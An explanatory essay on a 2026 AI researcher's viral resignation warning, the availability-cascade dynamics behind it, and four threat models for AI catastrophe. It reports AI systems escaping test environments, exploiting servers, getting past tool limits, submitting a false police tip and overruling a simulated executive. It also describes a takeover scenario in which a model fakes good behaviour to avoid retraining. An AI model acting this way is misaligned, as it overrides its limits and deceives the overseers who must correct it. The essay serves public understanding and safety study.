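Official interest then cooled. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its alignment work, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026) argues in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that much of the public took these resignations for an internal company story, a follow-up to the board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier. In February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety.

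Writers then found a wider audience by turning the argument into a story. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month account of the near future by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors. In it, AI systems automate AI research, and in one of two endings they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vance said in May that he had read it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September and reached the New York Times bestseller list. In October, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, with signers from across the political spectrum, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

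In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that several models had coordinated the attack without their developers noticing, and that systems at Anthropic and Meta had also accessed the internet without permission. That month more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies (roughly 1,300, according to The Daily Wire) asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan were among them, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, as was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

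This was the strongest warning so far, judging by who signed it, but it got far less attention than one of the signatories' junior colleagues did in September.

### What Coxon wrote

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time, he posted seven messages on X. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces nearly all of them.

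He began by announcing that he had resigned and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. According to him, the people building them earnestly believed that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and many senior people admitted more fear in private than to the press.

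He then addressed the question the companies had faced since 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", its office chat program.

His last two posts were more hopeful than the coverage suggested. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more likely. But he added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

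Very little of this is testimony about wrongdoing. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His report of what colleagues said in private was the only part that required an insider, and outsiders couldn't check it.

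### "Jacob is correct here"

Some of those colleagues confirmed it within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied, "Jacob is correct here", and wrote that he and others really believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so.

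Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might come from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This follow-up was repeated less widely than the 10% figure, as was his time frame. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, a little over three years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly in the text, but the summary at the top of the page gives his prediction as over 10% "this decade".

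### 169 million views

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views by the next day and 142 million after about 36 hours, according to Axios. By the morning of 13 September paddo counted 169 million, so about five-sixths of those views came in the first day and a half. The total was about 28 times the 6.1 million views that Leike's 2024 resignation post had drawn. It was also about 170 times the roughly 1 million drawn by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril".

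X counts a view each time a post appears on a signed-in user's screen, so someone who sees it on a phone and again on a laptop counts twice. The view count therefore doesn't support Huamani's claim that the posts reached more than 100 million "people" overnight, or Lichtenberg's description, at one point, of the views as accounts. X has also changed how it chooses what to show people since 2024, so the comparison with Leike is rough, but no plausible correction would eliminate a 28-fold difference.

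Many politicians, most of them Democrats, responded within two days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had announced plans to ban superintelligence the week before, said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. More surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as "one of Washington's loudest advocates for beating China" in AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than after earlier staff warnings and included members of Congress who rarely say much about AI.

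In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. He noted that some people expected the end of humanity and others saw the warning as marketing before a share sale. "Either way," he wrote, "governments must now step in." Burnham was more guarded, saying that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to keep people safer. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* puts his remarks beside Hubinger's, but Burnham was answering a question in Parliament about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from British safety testers.

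Many British politicians knew the argument before Coxon gave them an audience for it. ControlAI, a campaign group, had been briefing members of Parliament on extinction risk since September 2024, and over 100 had backed its campaign by February 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate that January by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about the escaped OpenAI agents in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present on 8 September, hours before Coxon posted anything.

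### Why this resignation?

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when people at AI companies left or issued mass statements over safety, several involving more senior people. He thinks the argument was much the same each time and that the public had changed, mainly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Several polls found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey didn't think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Other polls found that at least 71% would oppose one near their home. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. Many people also feared for their jobs.

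This anger must have helped, since people who already dislike an industry will readily believe that it is reckless. But the dates fit this explanation less well than Lichtenberg suggests. Sharma's resignation got a million views in February, just as opinion was turning. The July letter had far more senior names on it and came when the anger was well established, but it didn't get a comparable reaction. Anger about electricity bills can explain why people wanted to hear something bad about AI companies in 2026, but not why they chose this warning over other criticisms.

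The messages also differed. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes is a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's letter was even vaguer. He wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises, and Gizmodo found that his footnote led to a book on CosmoErotic Humanism. The signers of the July letter wanted help with pacing. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone within a few years, a claim that is easy to understand and remember.

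A better explanation, I would have thought for any reader comparing the episodes, is what his colleagues did next.

Former employees had made such claims before, as Newport observes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and the shock came from the replies. According to paddo, the companies' staff had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations. This time, a reader who suspected that Coxon was a crank could see Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the same company, agreeing with him and adding a number. Hubinger's reply also put the post in front of his own followers. It is hard to say how much the reply helped the post spread, because it came on the same night as most of the early growth.

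Some critics suspected a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared his thread within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and suspects that Coxon told safety groups beforehand and asked them to share the thread. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he considers such coordination normal and believes Coxon was sincere. Coordination also can't explain the scale of the response. Hinton's departure from Google was a New York Times exclusive, and publicists launch books with far more planning than this. Lambert says nobody involved, including Coxon, expected anything close to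 the attention the warning received.

Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which dried out during 2026 because AI had solved famous problems in mathematics and broken into a real company's computers. This explanation deserves more attention than it has had. In 2023 readers had to imagine an AI system escaping its makers' control, but by September 2026 they could have seen several in the news, though none had done anything close to killing people.

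### How a cascade works

All these explanations concern why the post caught on. In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an explanation for how a warning keeps spreading once it has caught on. They called the process an availability cascade. It starts from people's habit, which psychologists had described in the 1970s, of judging how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When someone expresses a fear in public, the danger comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and mention it themselves, which makes it come to mind more easily still.

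People also learn from each other's apparent beliefs, which can go wrong even if everyone is sensible. Suppose people must decide in turn whether a danger is real. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. The first two both suspect the danger is real, and say so. The third has the opposite hunch, but two hunches outweigh one, so the third agrees with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million people can end up agreeing because of two hunches. If the danger isn't real, there is a one in nine chance (⅓ × ⅓) that the first two will both be wrong and mislead everyone else.

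Reputation adds to this, because some people go along with a belief they privately doubt to avoid looking callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", people who try to start a cascade. The term covers honest campaigners as well as cynical ones.

Coxon posted his warning, and colleagues agreed with it. The size of the response then became news itself, and most reports gave the view count near the top. A hostile writer in The Daily Wire complained that by the next night Coxon was on "pretty much every TV station". Politicians had to comment on a subject their voters had just seen on television. A viewer who watched Sanders and Cruz agree might well take that as a further sign that the danger was real, but both senators had read the same posts as everybody else and had no new evidence.

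Mowshowitz, a writer on AI whom paddo quotes, called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people already believe something but have kept quiet, and each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. This differs from an availability cascade, in which people come to believe what they keep hearing. The term fits the Anthropic researchers better than the public, though the researchers hadn't kept very quiet. Their views were mostly public already, but millions of people hadn't noticed. Amodei had given Axios his 25% figure the year before, and the July letter had over a thousand names on it.

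Cascades are also hard to predict. In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, thousands of people chose songs by unknown bands on a website. The researchers split them into groups that could see only their own members' downloads. One middling song ranked first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. Resignation posts differ from songs, but the result is a reason to distrust any simple explanation of why Coxon succeeded where Sharma failed. If September 2026 could happen again, a different post might spread, or no post might.

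### What the views can't show

The post's 169 million views are almost no evidence about whether superintelligence is dangerous. A fact is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If superintelligence were going to be harmless, the post would still have been frightening, Hubinger would still have agreed with it, and people would still have been angry about data centres. The post would have had about as many views, because the people who shared it could not know whether superintelligence would be harmless. Many of the views presumably came from people who thought Coxon was wrong.

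As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade in Kuran and Sunstein's theory can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. If the alarm grew by imitation, that isn't evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

The replies from current staff are better evidence than the view count, since these people work with models that the public hasn't seen. But their opinions aren't independent. They work in the same building, read the same arguments and talk to each other, and people who fear superintelligence may be more likely to take a job in alignment. Lambert says that staff at the leading companies, Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgment, though he grants that they have repeatedly been right about AI's progress. Hubinger is well placed to judge the risk, but his 10% is a considered opinion, not a measurement, and would still be one if a hundred colleagues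 agreed with him.

### Anthropic becomes the target

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

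Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch, but Coxon didn't think a private company should make such decisions at all. paddo complained that Amodei had accepted Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite". On this view, Amodei and Coxon really disagreed about who gets to control the technology, and agreeing with Coxon in public was a way for Amodei to keep control of it.

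David Sacks, a sceptic who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, also attacked Anthropic. He wanted its planned public share sale halted until someone had fully investigated Coxon's claims, according to The Daily Wire. Wanting that investigation doesn't require believing that AI will kill everyone. Sacks had earlier dismissed Anthropic's safety warnings as a "sales pitch", and he still distrusted its motives.

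## How does vague unease differ from a specific threat model?

A person who feels uneasy about AI expects something terrible to happen. A person with a threat model can say how it would happen. The term comes from computer security, where engineers who protect a bank's website start by writing down who might attack it, what those attackers can do and how they would get in. "We might be hacked" doesn't tell anyone whether to fix the software or train the staff. For AI, a threat model has to answer seven questions:

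1. Who or what acts?
2. With which abilities?
3. For what reason?
4. By what steps does this lead to the harm?
5. Over what time?
6. Which defences fail?
7. What early signs would show that it was happening?

People with only a vague fear can rarely answer the last question, about which signs to expect. It may be the most useful one, because if an expected sign doesn't appear, there is less reason to worry.

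AI companies write specific threat models themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section called "Threat model" and a list of specific pathways to harm. In a similar report the year before, Anthropic (2025) limited the scope at the outset to harm that comes largely from a model's own actions, excluding harm that people intend.

### One sentence, seven questions

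The most quoted line of Coxon's resignation thread was that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This gives a time limit and a death toll, but little else. "AI" might mean a chatbot that helps a terrorist, a future system acting on its own, or thousands of ordinary programs running banks and armies. The line leaves out why and how any of these would kill people, which defences would fail, and what a reader could look out for next year. "Could" covers any probability above zero, so the claim would not be disproved even if everyone was still alive in 2031.

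Coxon's other posts named the actor, a self-improving superintelligence, and some of its abilities, but didn't explain why it would use them against people.

Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. At least four are common, and people who repeat Coxon's line may have different ones in mind.

### Misuse by people

In the simplest account, a small group wants to kill a great many people and AI supplies the skill they lack. They get access to a capable model and trick it into ignoring its safety training. They use it to make a disease that spreads easily and kills most of those it infects. They release it in several cities, and nobody develops a vaccine in time. An early sign would be tests in which beginners do much better at dangerous laboratory work with a model's help than without it.

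Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring on the end of the world, had money and trained chemists, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people, and its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody. People who fear misuse worry that AI could give a group like this the skill it lacked.

Present systems have shown some of the early steps. Safety training fails often enough that companies don't rely on it. Klein, of Anthropic, told CyberScoop that "we know all models can be jailbroken", meaning tricked into breaking their rules, when he explained how the company had caught a Chinese hacking operation that used Claude. The company looked for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a single request to scan a computer for weaknesses may be innocent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes as a wake-up call a 2022 study in which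 a drug company found that its software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX, though the researchers didn't make any.

The last step is the weakest. It takes much more than a design to make a weapon, and a weapon that kills millions would still fall far short of killing everybody, including people on remote islands and the attackers themselves. Misuse is probably the easiest of the four routes to believe as an account of a catastrophe, but it is much less convincing as an account of extinction.

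### A machine that takes control

In the route Coxon and Hubinger had in mind, a company's AI becomes good enough to do AI research, and each version helps build the next until people can no longer check the results. One version has goals nobody intended, but it behaves well in tests because it can tell that bad behaviour would lead its makers to retrain it. Meanwhile it gains access to computers, money and people who will do things for it, and by the time it acts openly, nobody can switch it off.

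Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, calls this a decisive risk, meaning that the existential catastrophe comes suddenly. She traces the reasoning to two theses of Nick Bostrom's. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would want some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining more resources. Each gain makes the next one easier, because a paperclip machine that takes over some computers can plan better, which helps it take over more. Kasirzadeh points out that nothing in the scenario slows this down the way a shortage of prey limits the number of wolves.

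Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the unwanted behaviour of a present system, Claude, into four groups. Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), testers had asked a small model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police later found the tip marked as spam.

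Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it found or in what share of runs they happened, so outsiders can't tell whether such behaviour is common.

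Earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left it online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as bad. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in separate tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations.

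AI systems have ignored limits to finish a task and have got into real computers, but nobody has caught one pursuing a long-term plan of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals", although it had seen the model willing to misbehave to get a task done. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and did so before the summer's incidents.

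Going around an obstacle to reach a goal is what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. The machine it describes has no ill will toward people, just as Claude had none toward the Philadelphia police. A sceptic can still fairly say that a program which fills in the wrong form is faulty software, which nobody expects to take over the world. The weakest link in the argument is the step from a system that cheats on today's task to one that pursues a hidden goal for years.

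Researchers try to study that step by staging situations in which a model has a motive to misbehave. Anthropic describes its case studies as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once researchers have seen a model alter records or mislabel a transcript, they can measure how often it happens. But they design the scenarios themselves, which limits what the results prove. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a simulated Dario Amodei told it to stop. Many readers will agree with Claude, but it still overruled the person in charge, and someone worried about control can't count on always agreeing with a machine that does so.

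Today's defences deal with clumsy escape attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In the takeover account, these defences fail because the system is cleverer than whatever is watching it, a claim that no incident so far can test.

### Handing over decisions bit by bit

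Humans could also lose control gradually, without anyone intending it. A company lets AI set its prices because its competitors do, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because it is cheaper. Each decision makes sense at the time. After twenty years, few people remember how to do the work, the systems mostly deal with each other, and the officials nominally in charge can't overrule them without shutting down things that everyone needs. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, attributes the danger to interactions between social systems, each "moving away from human influence and control" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

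Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is similar but ends suddenly. Small disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, no AI system could have caused the collapse alone. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

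She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that trouble spreads fast, but not that people can't recover, and after Covid they largely did. Irreversibility is therefore the weakest part of her account. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small interacting harms. She considers the complexity realistic and wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she doesn't say where the thresholds are, so her account still lacks the early signs that would make it testable.

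The first steps of a handover are easy to find, partly because they look like ordinary business. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding. When the company searched 481 million transcripts for misbehaviour by Claude, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed them. That was sensible, since no team of people could have read so many, but it also meant that people were relying on an AI system for their account of what AI systems had done.

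### Rivalry between states

In the last account, the danger starts with governments. Two of them believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the other, and each suspects that its rival is close. They skip safety tests to save time, and they let AI control weapons because human officers react too slowly. One side then attacks the other's data centres while it still can, and the war becomes nuclear. Alternatively, nobody attacks, and the winner of the race switches on a system it had no time to check, which then takes control as in the earlier account.

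Companies already show the first step on a smaller scale. Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that stopping the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate, since any left out could carry on.

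The decision to attack is the least plausible step in this scenario. Nuclear powers have had reasons to strike first since 1949, and none has done so. Tests of AI models reveal little about this scenario because most of its steps are human choices, which even a perfectly obedient model wouldn't prevent. The early signs would be in military orders and broken-off negotiations.

### Could AI do without people?

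The takeover account has attracted the most detailed criticism. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and ask how it could wipe people out.

They dispute the popular analogy that more intelligent species drive less intelligent ones to extinction, arguing that intelligence isn't the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped kill three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI does none of these at present. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity and chips. They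 argue that a superintelligence would know this and look after humans as humans should look after the plants that make their oxygen.

AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction all ran by themselves. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, and call each major step towards it a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They count giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction as another checkpoint, and would want to stop that even if the AI were stupid.

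They are right that the analogy proves little, but someone who fears that a machine will kill people as a by-product could use the same example. The plants had no intelligence or hostility and still ruined the environment for other species by growing.

The argument from dependence is stronger, but dependence protects people only while it lasts, and companies are working hard to automate exactly the jobs on the list. A machine that understood its position would have a reason to cooperate until the factories ran themselves, so its good behaviour before then would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards. It might not even need to wait for full automation, since it would need far fewer than eight billion people to work for it, and it could pay them or lie to them. The essay proposes to counter manipulation by teaching people to resist AI-assisted scams, much as employers train staff to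 spot phishing emails. This is good advice about scams, but it seems optimistic as a defence against a machine assumed to be better than any human at nearly everything.

The checkpoints are the most useful part of the essay because they provide early signs, which most warnings lack. If robots still can't run a mine in 2035, people should worry less about this route. But a checkpoint works only if somebody stops there, and at each one, whoever carries on can profit. In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, governments help AI build robot factories because they are afraid of falling behind each other. The essay is right that believers still have to explain how a machine would get from controlling computers to controlling the physical economy within a few years.

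Richards and colleagues also compare the fear to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then any probability above zero outweighs every other problem. They ask whether people who accept this should want to bomb data centres, and suspect that most AI researchers would say no, though Yudkowsky more or less says yes. The comparison works well against someone who argues from a one-in-a-billion chance, but a 10% chance of dying is worrying even if extinction isn't infinitely bad. The real disagreement is therefore over how likely extinction is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the more ordinary point that an unlikely harm can deserve as much concern as a likely one if it is severe enough.

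### What does 10% tell a listener?

Suppose three people each put p(doom) at 10%. One is thinking of engineered diseases and wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Another fears that a machine will take control and wants training to stop. The third fears a war with China and thinks a pause by one side would make it more likely. They would vote differently on almost any bill, even though they gave the same probability.

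Some published estimates openly combine the routes. When Dario Amodei gave his often-quoted range of 10–25%, he said it combined the risk of the model itself going wrong with that of "something going wrong with people, organizations, nation states", which covers at least three of the four routes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how hard alignment is and how institutions respond. The same person might honestly say 40% if governments do nothing and 5% if they act.

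Insiders often use 10% to express uncertainty. Outsiders, as in Axios's comparison with Boeing, take it as a failure rate, which engineers calculate by testing many parts and counting the failures. They misunderstand where the number comes from, but their alarm is reasonable, because no regulator would approve an aircraft whose makers couldn't tell whether the risk of a crash was 1% or 20%.

The largest source of expert estimates is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put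 the risk at 10% or more, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

The highest figures came from a version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice that for the general question. These probabilities can't both be right, since every disaster of that kind is also a disaster caused by AI. The effect is well known to psychologists. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher odds, even though their scenario was bound to be less likely. A detailed threat model is easier to check than a vague fear, but it can also sound more probable than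 it is.

Critics doubt the survey for other reasons. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* places it in the context of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with its resources and ranks AI alongside nuclear weapons as a threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher replies that misunderstandings have made its methods look weaker than they are.

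*Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard et al., 2024) cites a tournament in which "superforecasters", people with good forecasting records on other subjects, put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The paper concludes that the threat is low and that poor education about AI is one of the main causes of the fear. But a good record at predicting elections may not help much with an event that has never happened, and even a 0.38% chance of extinction equates to about 30 million expected deaths at the current world population.

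*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI to find the beliefs behind their disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many people who doubt the danger still think researchers should take it seriously.

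About 63% of the people Field surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried tended to know the least about such ideas. Field thinks this may help explain why they weren't worried. It's equally possible that people who find the whole subject implausible don't read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme, and they knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

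### "Receipts, proof, timelines"

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Vagueposting means hinting online at something alarming without saying what it is. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* had used the same word for Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter in February. Lorenz wanted proof of specific negligence that somebody could correct, and predicted that generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, agreed that Coxon had revealed nothing about the companies' practices that wasn't already public.

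Forlini, who reported both complaints, largely shared them. Coxon hadn't named a project to shut down or a law to pass, and his posts didn't help a friend of Forlini's who asked her what to do about the AI apocalypse. She still thought the warning had some value, because if a researcher can speak out without producing a file of evidence, others may find it easier to do the same.

Coxon replied to Lorenz that people need only look at what the chief executives say in public. That is a good defence against the charge that he made it up, but the executives are vague too. He could have linked to *AI 2027*, which gives steps and dates, and which he praised in another interview, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

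A better defence is that nobody can fully specify a danger that has no precedent. With no records to study, researchers rely on scenarios and expert opinion. Nor can anyone list the moves of a cleverer opponent. This excuses some vagueness, though less than people sometimes claim. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He didn't know which element, and nobody discovered that uranium could split until five years later, but he could say what to look for and why it mattered. Someone who fears superintelligence can likewise say which abilities a dangerous system would need, and which test results would change their mind, without predicting the system's final moves.

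Lorenz's complaint also combines negligence with the danger of extinction. Negligence leaves documents, and Coxon could have described any negligence he had seen. A future extinction can't leave documents, so the closest thing to evidence of that danger is the record of what AI systems have already done. The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic published its assessment of the four hacking incidents, with far more detail than he had given.

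### An hour at Harvard

A survey at Harvard on 11 March 2026 tested how people respond to hearing the argument at length. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

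When they arrived, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. Afterwards, the average was 56.9%. Kestin and Soares lead with the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters.

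Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, too few to conclude much from. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's.

Kestin and Soares list many of the limits themselves. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The question told them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates. No comparison group heard a sceptic for an hour, and newcomers who did might have moved just as far in the other direction. One of the two people who ran the study was also the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The survey asked how likely a catastrophe was but not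 how it would happen, so it can't show whether newcomers left with a threat model or just a higher estimate.

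## How many people fear extinction, and what do the polls measure?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster that they were concerned AI might threaten human survival. In June, 27% of American voters told another that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In 2023, about 4% of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Opinion changed over those years, but most of the difference between these numbers comes from the polls asking different questions.

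### Concern, likelihood, rank and salience

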